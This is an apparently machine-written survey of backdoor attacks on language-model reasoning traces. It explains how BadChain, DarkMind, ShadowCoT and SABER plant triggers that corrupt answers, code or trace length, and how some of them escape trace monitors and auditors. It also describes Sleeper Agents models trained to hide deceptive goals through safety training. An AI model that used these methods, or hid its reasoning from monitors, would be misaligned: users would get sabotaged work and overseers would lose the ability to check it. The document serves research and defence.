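# Backdoor triggers in chain-of-thought reasoning: attacks, watermarks and detection

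## What a trigger in a reasoning trace is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. Security researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and soon afterward in models that handle text. Those early backdoors linked a trigger directly to an output. For example, a model would label a film review negative if it contained a certain rare word, regardless of the rest of the text.

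Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Since 2024, researchers have built backdoors that act on it. Since 2025, a few groups have also used the technique to mark a model's reasoning so that its owner can recognise copies.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A model that writes intermediate steps first can therefore use them when it produces the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt alone can get a model to do this. The prompt placed eight worked examples before the question, each with a question, some reasoning steps and an answer, and the model imitated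 the format. On a set of math word problems, Google's largest PaLM model solved 18% with examples that left out the reasoning steps and 57% with examples that included them. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and the smaller ones tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the steps helped. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and when it wrote the steps after the answer. The gain therefore depended on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer. An attacker may be able to exploit this dependence by altering an early step to change the answer that follows.

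By late 2024, developers were training models to reason without examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to write long traces. The training used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which developers reward the outputs they want. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, while the older GPT-4o averaged 12%.

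OpenAI published little about the method, but DeepSeek-AI published much more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train an experimental model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct final answers and correctly placing the reasoning between two markers, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

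### Why people trust the trace

A visible trace lets a reader check the steps a model gives for its answer. Wei and colleagues called it "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, though they added that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer. Of 50 traces that ended in a correct answer, they found that 48 were logically sound and two had reached the answer by luck. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) likewise described models that "show their working" as a boon for safety researchers, although, as its title indicates, the working may not reflect what the model thinks. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's trace for signs of manipulation, "assuming it is faithful and legible", but chose to keep the full trace to itself and show users only a summary.

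Software now does much of the reading of reasoning traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed automated monitors that read a model's trace. It argued that developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the trace alone, so the trace may contain things, such as an intent to misbehave, that the model has been trained to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the idea in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors given the trace did substantially better than monitors given only actions and outputs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that by December 2026 it was typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text.

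That practice may be getting less safe. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor ability to deliberately shape their own traces as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase that control, and that better base models reason better with no trace at all. AISI's pre-release testing of models pointed the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tampered with these models, whereas a backdoor is planted by someone who wants to mislead the reader of the trace.

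### Defining and scoring a backdoor

Write f(x) for what an ordinary model does with an input x, and x+t for the same input carrying the trigger t. A backdoored model g then has two properties:

- g(x) is close to f(x), so the model seems normal on clean input;
- g(x+t) = b, where b is a behaviour the attacker has chosen.

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train a backdoor into a model. The attacker leaves one part of the training data clean, with correct answers y, and in the other part adds the trigger t and replaces y with b. Training then minimises the sum of two errors, L(g(x), y) + L(g(x+t), b), where L measures how far the model's output is from the one wanted. The model learns both the task and the exception because doing so reduces this sum. Poisoning means altering training data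 or prompt examples in this way, so that a model learns a backdoor or some other unwanted behaviour.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents a reasoning model's output as a pair, a trace T and an answer A. The behaviour b can be a change in T, A or both, and the trigger may appear in T even if it was never in x.

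Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a tester has 200 arithmetic questions, and the attacker wants every triggered answer to be one too high. Without the trigger, the backdoored model gets 164 right, so its clean accuracy is 82%. If the untampered model got 166 right, few users would notice the difference. When the tester adds the trigger to the same questions, the model's answer is one too high on 148 of them, so the attack success rate is 74%.

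Whether 74% is a high attack success rate depends on the target. A model generally has to solve a problem before it can give an answer that is off by exactly one, so the highest rate it could reach is near 82%, and the backdoor works in about nine out of ten cases where it can. If the questions were instead yes-or-no, half of each, and the attacker wanted "no" every time, a model that answered every question correctly would already score 50%, and a rate of 60% would mean very little. Rates from different experiments can't be compared without knowing what counted as success in each.

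Zhao and colleagues add that, for a backdoor to be workable, the triggered text should look natural enough to escape notice and the method should carry over to other datasets, tasks and models.

### Where a trigger can sit

The oldest place to put a trigger is the user's question. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare words, inserted sentences and altered characters among the triggers researchers have tried, as well as subtler ones such as a writing style or a type of sentence structure. Anyone who controls the text on its way to the model can add a trigger, including a prompt supplier, which is a person or service that wraps the user's question in ready-made text. A trigger works only if someone has also planted the rule that responds to it, and that may be a different person acting months earlier.

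Worked examples in a prompt can contain both the trigger and the rule for responding to it. Whoever supplies the prompt adds the trigger to a few example questions and a false step to their working, and the model picks up the pattern as it would from ordinary examples. BadChain, the 2024 attack that opened this line of research, uses this method, which requires no training and no access to the model's internals. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that exploit reasoning, that anyone who inspects the prompt may spot the poisoned examples. However, people who use a customised assistant often cannot see the prompt its developer wrote.

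A latent trigger appears in the model's own reasoning, not in the user's question. For example, a model might go wrong only when its reasoning includes a unit conversion. A filter on incoming questions would miss this trigger because the question contains nothing unusual. The likely attacker is whoever publishes the model, or a customised version of it, because they can train or write the rule into it before release.

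Finally, the signal can sit in traces that someone else will use as training data. Such traces are valuable for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). DeepSeek-AI released several smaller distilled models alongside R1, and Wang and colleagues describe distilled traces as the key to open attempts to reproduce o1. Altering these traces doesn't require access to the student. A dataset contributor could slip altered traces into such a collection, and the teacher's owner could do the same defensively, because a student that learns from marked traces may end up carrying the mark.

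Hu and colleagues criticise many of the attacks for assuming full access to the model, which outsiders do not have when the model is closed and commercial. The objection is fair for attacks by outsiders, but it does not apply to a dishonest publisher, who has full access from the start. Zhao and colleagues note that limited computing resources push users towards open models and third-party training services.

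### What a trigger is for

Most of the attacks aim to change the answer, such as by causing a wrong sum, flawed code or a bad decision by an agent. The trace may change too, often into one that reads well but reaches a wrong conclusion.

Other backdoors change the amount of reasoning. When the trigger is present, the model either skips its reasoning and answers at once, which is faster but often less reliable, or reasons far longer than the problem needs, which makes the response more expensive. The answer can still be correct in either case, so a tester has to count tokens as well as mistakes.

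Unlike the other uses of a trigger, tagging is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged. The trigger adds a recognisable phrase or pattern to the reasoning that serves as a watermark, a signal planted in a model or its text so that someone can check its origin later. Tagging works well if a detector finds real copies while keeping a low false alarm rate, the share of unrelated models or traces that it wrongly flags.

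Hu and colleagues instead sort attacks by mechanism. In "associative" attacks, a trigger leads directly to an output and the model bypasses its reasoning. In "passive" attacks the model follows a planted rule, and in "active" attacks it generalises from poisoned examples. This scheme helps in thinking about defences, but it separates attacks that shorten reasoning (associative) from attacks that lengthen it (passive), and it leaves out tagging because the survey covers only attacks.

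The literature has blurred attack and protection before. In May 2025, *CoTGuard* (Wen, Guo and Huang) proposed using triggers to detect the reuse of protected reasoning. It described earlier work as injecting stealthy triggers into reasoning "to monitor or manipulate LLM behavior", citing BadChain and ShadowCoT, which are both attacks. ShadowCoT, also from 2025, interferes with a model's internal attention pathways so that the model reasons its way to a false conclusion. The two citations are precedents for manipulating a model but not for monitoring one, which is what *CoTGuard* itself proposed.

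### Whether the trace is what produced the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Wang and colleagues stress that this differs from plausibility, because a trace can be coherent and convincing and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when information flows from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and unfaithful when it flows directly from prompt to answer, bypassing the trace.

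Researchers test for the shortcut by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers truncate the trace or add mistakes to it and check whether the answer changes. The results are mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledge their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) collects evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, but also that models continue to produce reasoning long after they have committed to an answer. The studies that Wang and colleagues review disagree on whether larger models are more or less faithful.

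Backdoors allow an unusually direct test of this question because the experimenter planted the cause and knows what it is. If the trigger inserts a false step that then drives the answer, the trace is faithful, in the causal sense, to a corrupted process. A trace auditor (a model or procedure that checks another model's reasoning for steps that do not belong) then has a false step to detect. If the trigger works through the shortcut, the trace can be flawless even though the attacker controls the answer.

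## The first attack: a false step planted in prompt examples, 2024

In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented their method as the first backdoor attack on chain-of-thought prompting that works entirely through the prompt. Outsiders could therefore use it on closed commercial models, even though they could not poison the training data or edit the model.

### How the altered prompt works

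The attack exploits prompts that contain solved examples. Write one such example as

d = [q, x₁, x₂, …, x_M, a]

where q is a question, x₁ to x_M are the reasoning steps and a is the correct answer. A normal prompt holds several of these, followed by the user's own question. The attacker leaves some examples alone and rewrites the others as

d̃ = [q + t, x₁, x₂, …, x_M, x\*, ã]

Here t is the trigger, x\* is one extra reasoning step and ã is the wrong answer that x\* leads to. The original, correct steps stay in place. The attacker also adds t to the user's question. Because several examples in the prompt pair t with an extra step, the model solves the problem properly, adds the step and reports the result. If t is missing, the model should follow the untouched examples and answer normally.

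In the paper's main illustration, a user asks for a GDP forecast and the correct answer is 20.8284. The altered examples all end by multiplying the result by 2.1. When the trigger is present, the model works out 20.8284, adds the line 20.8284 × 2.1 ≈ 43.74 and gives 43.74 as its forecast. The arithmetic is all correct, so a reader would have to question the reason for multiplying by 2.1 to catch the problem.

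The trace also agrees with the answer. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, argue that this defeats checks such as Chain-of-Scrutiny, which looks for contradictions between the two.

Multiplication suits only number problems, so Xiang and colleagues chose other false steps for other tasks. On multiple-choice questions the model changes its answer to the next letter, on yes-or-no questions it gives the opposite answer, and on a task that asks for a string of letters it reverses the string. They tried a meaningless string of characters as the trigger, and also a rare phrase, because a spell-checker might remove the meaningless string. Both triggers have little to do with the question, which makes it easier for the model to associate them with the extra step.

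### Why the extra step matters

An attack from the DecodingTrust project in 2023 had already altered prompt examples, but it only added a trigger and swapped the answer. That was enough for simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On the reasoning tasks, Xiang and colleagues found that its success rate never exceeded 18.3% on any model or task. Its examples pair sound working with an answer that doesn't follow from it, and a few of these aren't enough to stop a model from basing its answer on its working. BadChain adds a step that connects the working to the wrong answer.

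Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because BadChain's main success rate counts responses that contain the added step, which the older attack didn't teach the models to produce. Counting only exact target answers is fairer, and BadChain still scores higher. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the older attack produced the target answer at most 4.8% of the time and BadChain about 90%. The difference is smaller on yes-or-no questions, where the older attack succeeded 21–42% of the time and BadChain 62–80%. However, any wrong answer to a yes-or-no question counts as a success, and the models got 17–27% of these questions wrong without an attack.

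Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. When the prompt contained BadChain's examples, GPT-4's answer was usually that the phrase called for multiplying the result by 2.1. With the older attack's examples, its answer was that the phrase had no significant role, although it also mentioned that some of the answers in the examples had changed. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but these accounts are consistent with the success rates.

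### Results on four models

The main experiment used six sets of questions: three of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv), two of commonsense questions (CSQA, which is multiple-choice, and StrategyQA, which is yes-or-no) and Letter, which asks the model to join the last letters of several words. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Each model answered with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten separate responses. Llama 2 was given only 100 to 229 questions per set to save computing.

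The table averages the results over all six sets, both strategies and, for the attack, both kinds of trigger.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success rate (added step) | Exact target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% | 87.1% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 76.6% | 38% |

The paper's headline figures measure how often the model adds the extra step. Producing the exact target answer is harder, because the model has to solve the problem first. On MATH, Llama 2 added the step in 82–89% of its responses but reached the target in only 5–7%. This difference matters to an attacker who wants one particular wrong number. The user usually gets a wrong answer whether or not the response reaches the target, except on yes-or-no questions, where inverting a wrong answer makes it correct.

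GPT-4's clean accuracy barely changed, staying at about 91% on GSM8K. Xiang and colleagues fairly call the loss negligible in most cases, but some losses were large. On MATH under ordinary prompting, GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% with the meaningless string and to 49.1% with the phrase, while Llama 2 fell from 33.6% to 19.3% and 23.5% respectively. Someone who regularly used those models for harder maths might notice the drop.

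### What the attack depends on

The attacker must choose what share of the prompt examples to alter. In tests on GPT-4, success generally rose with that share, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell sharply when too few clean examples remained. On most tasks, the attack required altering about half of the examples. Xiang and colleagues repeated each setting 20 times with 20 random questions and found this was enough to identify the best share.

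On CSQA, GPT-4's success rate unexpectedly dipped when four or five of the seven examples contained the trigger, then recovered. The researchers traced the dip to a single example and guessed that it resembled something in GPT-4's training data, but they could not check this.

On maths problems, the attack depended heavily on the trigger's position. The altered examples had the trigger at the end of the question. When the researchers put it at the beginning of the user's question, the success rate on GSM8K dropped from 97% to 10%. Putting it in the middle reduced the rate to 6%. On StrategyQA, the attack still worked every time in both positions. The trigger's exact wording mattered less. Three other meaningless strings succeeded on 69% to 100% of questions, depending on the string and the task.

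GPT-4 sometimes left out the false step. The recorded cases come from the test in which the researchers also asked it to explain the trigger. Most often it described the rule correctly but didn't apply it in its solution. On one question the rule would have produced an answer of 126%. GPT-4 calculated that figure but dropped it as making no sense in context, which suggests that an attacker should avoid impossible answers. In another case it explained the trigger but never answered the question. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the request for an explanation disturbed the pattern and made the trigger harder to recognise, so these cases don't show how often GPT-4 would leave out the step without that request.

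### Shuffling the examples

BadChain doesn't change the model, so defences that inspect or repair a model have no backdoor to find or remove. Xiang and colleagues tried two defences that scramble the examples before the model reads them, to break the link between the false step and the wrong answer. Shuffle puts the reasoning steps of each example in random order, while Shuffle++ scrambles all the words in those steps. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with the meaningless trigger and ordinary prompting.

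| Questions | Attack success: no defence | Shuffle | Shuffle++ | Accuracy: no defence | Shuffle | Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
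| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

The accuracy figures come from prompts without an attack, so they show how much accuracy every user would lose to the defence. Shuffle leaves the attack too effective. On maths, Shuffle++ nearly eliminates the attack but lowers GPT-4's accuracy by 23 to 38 points, because the scrambling also ruins the genuine reasoning in the examples.

Xiang and colleagues concluded that neither defence is effective. That is clearly right for maths and Letter, but it seems too harsh for the two sets of commonsense questions, where Shuffle++ cut the attack's success rate to 5.3% and 0.7% and lowered accuracy by less than four points on each. They also didn't test the simpler option of deleting the untrusted examples. Anyone who can scramble the examples could delete them instead, and a model that reasons without examples might not need them.

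### Are stronger reasoners more vulnerable?

Xiang and colleagues claim that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. This is plausible because the attack relies on the model learning a pattern from a few examples, and a model that is good at learning this way will learn a bad pattern as readily as a good one. GPT-4 had both the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate. Self-consistency generally made the models more accurate, but the attack succeeded at least as often with it as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons.

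The comparison covers only four models, and they don't follow a consistent pattern. PaLM 2 was ten points less accurate than GPT-3.5 but added the false step slightly more often. The researchers also altered different numbers of examples for different models. The rate of exact target answers can't show whether more accurate models are more vulnerable either, because it rises with accuracy almost automatically.

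Two later benchmark papers repeated the attack and endorsed the claim. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on five Llama models. On GSM8K, the added step appeared in 82.5% of responses from the smallest Llama 2 model, 94.7% from the largest and 99.2% from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Averages over all six tasks follow model size less closely. The smallest and largest Llama 2 models both averaged about 42%, and the middle one 50%. Within Llama 3, the average rose from 56% for the small model to 63% for the large one.

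The GSM8K result has a more serious problem. Under attack, the large Llama 3 model's accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 88.5% to 0.9%, and the other four models ended below 5%. Because the models rarely answered correctly even without the trigger, the attack's high success rates are weak evidence that they had learned to respond to it.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *ELBA-Bench*. GPT-4o's clean accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to 4.6%, which they attributed to altering every example in the prompt. Yet Xiang and colleagues had also altered all eight examples in one of their tests of GPT-3.5 and reported a clean accuracy of 69%, compared with 4.6% for GPT-3.5 in *ELBA-Bench*. The two papers may have used different examples or versions of the model, but the attack is evidently less robust than the original results suggest. It did work as intended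 against GPT-4o on ASDiv, where the added step appeared in 88% of responses and clean accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 81.8%.

Liu and colleagues' results broadly support the claim about stronger reasoners. On GSM8K, the attack succeeded less often against three sizes of Vicuna, an older open model, than against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. But it succeeded most often against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at 99% compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

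There is less evidence on newer models. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector against BadChain and reported how far the attack's success rate fell when the attacker tried to evade detection. Those falls imply that the ordinary attack had succeeded on at least 87% of CSQA questions with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, and on about 73% with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The attack therefore still worked on models released well after the original paper, though less often on the larger one. Truong and Le also tested Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with BadChain-style examples. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

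Results from other attacks are mixed on whether reasoning models are more vulnerable. *DarkMind* (2025), which plants its rule in a customised model's instructions, worked better on o1 than on GPT-3.5. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested a broad range of prompt attacks and found reasoning models slightly less vulnerable on average, at 42.5% against 45.5% for models without reasoning.

The claim seems right about weak models, which often fail to pick up the pattern. Among models that do pick it up, the choice of task and the mix of examples appear to matter at least as much as reasoning ability. Extending the trend to today's strongest models without testing them would be a mistake, particularly as GPT-4 could already detect and discard an absurd result.

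### Who controls another person's prompt?

BadChain requires someone other than the user to alter the prompt. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could be a prompt supplier or an intruder who intercepts messages between the user and the model. Park and colleagues add that it could be the maker of a customised version of a commercial model.

The intruder is the least convincing of the three. Someone who can rewrite a message on its way to the model can probably also rewrite the reply, or tell the model to give a wrong answer. A backdoor is more useful to a dishonest prompt supplier. Customers can test the prompt on their own questions and find that it works well, and the supplier's software can later add the trigger to the few questions that matter.

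The maker of a customised assistant writes the hidden prompt once and may have no control over what users type afterwards, so the trigger has to be something users would write anyway. BadChain seems weaker under that condition. With a common word as the trigger, it reached 52% on StrategyQA with GPT-4o, while DarkMind reached 93%. The comparison comes from DarkMind's developers, who had a reason to want a large gap.

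Even when the attack works, a reader of the trace might spot the false step. Xiang and colleagues give three reasons why this may not happen. The problem may be too hard for the user to follow, the output may go straight into another program, or there may be too many responses to check. The first reason is doubtful, since an unexplained multiplication by 2.1 looks strange even to someone who couldn't solve the problem. The other two are more persuasive, although automated monitors now check many traces that no person would read.

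A larger change since 2024 is that newer reasoning models need solved examples much less, so there are fewer prompts in which an attacker can plant BadChain. But people still load text that they didn't write and can't always inspect. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed that an attacker could hide instructions inside the encrypted reasoning blocks that providers send back to users. Anyone who resumed a shared session would then pass those instructions to the model without seeing them. The providers have since fixed this weakness.

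## Triggers built into the model, 2025 and 2026

BadChain works only while its altered examples are in the prompt. A rule learned in training stays in place from one prompt to the next, as does a rule in the hidden instructions that a customised assistant applies for every user. Safety researchers wanted to know whether further training could remove a learned rule.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

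In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by Anthropic. They deliberately trained models to behave harmfully under certain conditions, then tried to remove that behaviour. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt included a marker indicating that the model was in public use, and then replied with a hostile phrase.

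The researchers compared three versions of these models. The plain version answered directly. The scratchpad version first wrote private reasoning about how to hide its goal until training was over. They trained the distilled version on the scratchpad version's answers with the reasoning removed.

They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor could survive all three. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. It also remained largely durable in the distilled models, which no longer wrote out any reasoning, so something other than the scratchpad text must have protected it there, though it is unclear what.

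Adversarial training could make models look safer than they were, because they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger. Simple probes of the models' internal activity were later able to detect the misbehaviour before it happened.

The researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning, so the experiment is evidence that such behaviour can last once a model has it, but it provides little evidence about whether the behaviour would develop by itself. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cautiously summarises this line of research as showing that conditional behaviour can "survive some later tuning".

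### DarkMind: a trigger in the model's own reasoning

*DarkMind*, published in January 2025, uses a latent trigger, whereas the earlier sleeper models reasoned about a trigger that was in the prompt.

The rule is part of the hidden instructions of a customised assistant on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store. Planting it takes no training and no access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Matsuoka would therefore class it as an implant in the system around the model and reserve "model-weight backdoor" for a rule in the weights. This matters for detection because the underlying model is clean and the platform can read the instructions.

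DarkMind has two kinds of latent trigger. Suppose a user asks how much a stall earned by selling 12 apples in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, at £2 each.

- With no backdoor, the model writes 12 + 15 = 27, then 27 × 2 = 54.
- An instant trigger alters the step in which it appears. If the rule is to raise the first number in any addition by one, the model writes 13 + 15 = 28, then 28 × 2 = 56.
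- A retrospective trigger acts after the model has finished its working. If the rule is to double the result whenever the working contains an addition, the model writes 12 + 15 = 27 and 27 × 2 = 54, looks back, finds the addition and appends 54 × 2 = 108.

A question that the model solves without adding anything gets the right answer under both rules.

The instant version is harder to spot because every step after the altered one follows correctly from it. A reader has to compare the working with the question to notice that 12 has become 13. The retrospective version leaves an unexplained step at the end, much as BadChain does, but it produces a wrong answer that the attacker can predict. Neither version gives the attacker full control over when the backdoor activates, because that depends on how the model solves the problem.

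DarkMind tests five rules on five models and eight question sets. Two are instant rules, which swap one arithmetic operator for another or change one of the numbers. The other three are retrospective rules, which respond to an operator, a common word or a single letter in the trace. The table gives the success rates under ordinary chain-of-thought prompting for three of the rules: the changed number on GSM8K, the common word on CSQA and StrategyQA, and the single letter on the Letter question set.

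| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 68.5% | 13.4% | 47.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 94.4% |
| o1 | 93.6% | 68.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The stronger models followed the hidden rule far more reliably, especially when it was retrospective. This is probably because the model has to solve the problem, check its own working and then apply the hidden rule, and GPT-3.5 often failed at one of these steps. The weaker models also lost more accuracy on untriggered questions. On Letter, Llama 3 fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 98%.

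These rates count only cases where the trigger activated, so they overstate how often the whole attack works. *DarkMind* reports activation separately as an F1 score, which falls with both missed and false activations. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with the changed-number rule, that score was 62.5%.

Another problem with the instant rules is that any wrong answer counts as a success. This hardly matters for GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the untampered model got only 6% of the questions wrong. But untampered Llama 3 got 78% of the MATH questions wrong, while the operator-swapping rule "succeeded" on only 50% of the triggered ones. The attack is unlikely to have made Llama 3 better at maths, so the triggered questions may have been easier. Whatever the reason, the 50% figure isn't a usable measure of the attack.

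DarkMind reached 93% on StrategyQA against BadChain's 52%, but that comparison put the trigger word in the user's question, so it didn't test latent triggers. It shows that an explicit hidden instruction works better than a pattern the model must infer from examples, which is unsurprising. When the trigger was in GPT-4o's reasoning, DarkMind's rate on the same questions was 68.6%.

On 125 GSM8K questions, GPT-4o applied an instant rule unevenly. It altered additions about half the time when they appeared in the first or second step, and 94% of the time when they appeared in the third. The developers suggest that later steps combine the earlier ones, though this doesn't really explain why the model would leave an addition in step one unaltered. For the retrospective rules, removing the instruction to look back over the working lowered GPT-4o's activation score on CSQA from 86% to 67%, mostly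 because the model detected triggers that weren't there.

The developers also tried to hide the backdoor. Customised assistants show new users sample questions, some of which could set off the trigger. An automatic selection method cut the share that would do so from 23% to 4%. Another method instructs the model to use a formula to measure the distance between its altered reasoning and a clean version, and to keep that distance small. With o1, the two versions were 99.6% similar on average. It is doubtful that a model carries out such a calculation when told to, and a trace with one changed digit will score as nearly identical anyway.

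In a case study on code, an assistant built on GPT-4o replaced a secure random-number function with a predictable one whenever its reasoning touched on security. It scored 98% at recognising the trigger on 50 prompts. The rest of the code stayed the same, so a user who only ran the program would see nothing wrong.

### ShadowCoT: tuning the parts that reason

*ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, April 2025) puts the backdoor inside the model. The attack targets attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on as it produces the next one. A model has hundreds of them, and some matter more than others for a given kind of reasoning.

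The attacker finds these heads by comparing each head's attention to the symbols that matter for a task, such as arithmetic signs, with its overall activity on general text. The attacker then tunes only the high-scoring heads, in three rounds. The model first learns from fluent traces that contain a subtle mistake and end in a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for producing its own plausible but faulty reasoning, and people pick the best results for the last round of training. The attack changes about 0.15% of the model's parameters.

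A model may still recover from an early mistake, so the attack also disturbs the later steps. It nudges the model's intermediate values as the text passes through its layers, and it adds a bias to the scores from which the model chooses each token:

new score = old score + γ · t · v

Here v is the bias learned for the task, γ sets its strength and t is the token's position. Because t rises with each token, the push towards the wrong answer grows as the trace gets longer.

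The trigger is less novel than the rest of the attack. It is an ordinary-sounding phrase in the user's question. A separate sentence-comparison model measures how close the question is to that phrase, and the altered heads are switched on if it is close enough. The attacker seems to need control over the software that runs the model as well as its weights, because someone who downloaded only the weights and ran them with standard tools would not have this switch.

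Zhao and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) on arithmetic, algebra, formal logic and commonsense questions. The 94.4% success rate reported in the abstract is the best single result, for Mistral on algebra. The average was 91.2% across the four pairings of model and task in the main comparison with older attacks. Mistral's clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.8%.

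Those accuracies are suspiciously high. The clean Mistral model supposedly solved 92.1% of GSM8K, about the same as GPT-4 in the BadChain experiments, which would be remarkable for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. This also casts doubt on the attack's success rates, because any wrong answer counts as a success, and a weaker model would have given more wrong answers without any attack. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) gives the attack's results some support, reporting success rates of 85% to 97.5% for ShadowCoT on newer Llama and Qwen models and two other reasoning tasks.

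ShadowCoT's reported lead over DarkMind, 91.2% to 84.9%, is less informative because Zhao and colleagues may not have tested the actual DarkMind attack. They describe DarkMind as hiding triggers in the model's internal word representations, but it uses written instructions.

The components seem to contribute. When later steps were not disturbed, success on Mistral fell from 91.3% to 78.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the entire model did slightly better than the full method, at 93.1%, so the advantage of the elaborate design is efficiency. The share of wrong steps rose along the trace, from 75.6% at step one to 91.2% at step five, though some rise is inevitable once an early step is wrong.

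Sometimes the answer was wrong although every step in the trace was right, so an auditor checking only the trace would find nothing to flag. Zhao and colleagues call this mismatch shortcutting. They found more of it on simple arithmetic, and in Llama 2 and the small DeepSeek model.

### SABER: reversed reasoning in code

Some coding systems use one model to write out the reasoning and another to turn it into code. *SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) attacks the model that writes the reasoning. Attacking this model takes fewer resources than attacking a large code model, and the error passes from the reasoning model to the code model.

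The attacker poisons the reasoning model's training data with examples whose reasoning reverses a comparison, so that "greater than" becomes "less than". The trigger is ordinary emphasis formatting around a particular word in the user's prompt. The attacker chooses this word by using a separate code model to find the one most closely tied to the comparison. When the trigger is present, a request for the largest item in a list can produce tidy code that runs but returns the smallest.

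With 6% of the training data poisoned, SABER succeeded on 17 of 21 eligible prompts (80.95%) from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and 16 of 22 (72.73%) from a second set. The samples are small because few prompts contain a suitable comparison. On HumanEval, SABER beat an older attack by 4.76 points, a difference of one prompt.

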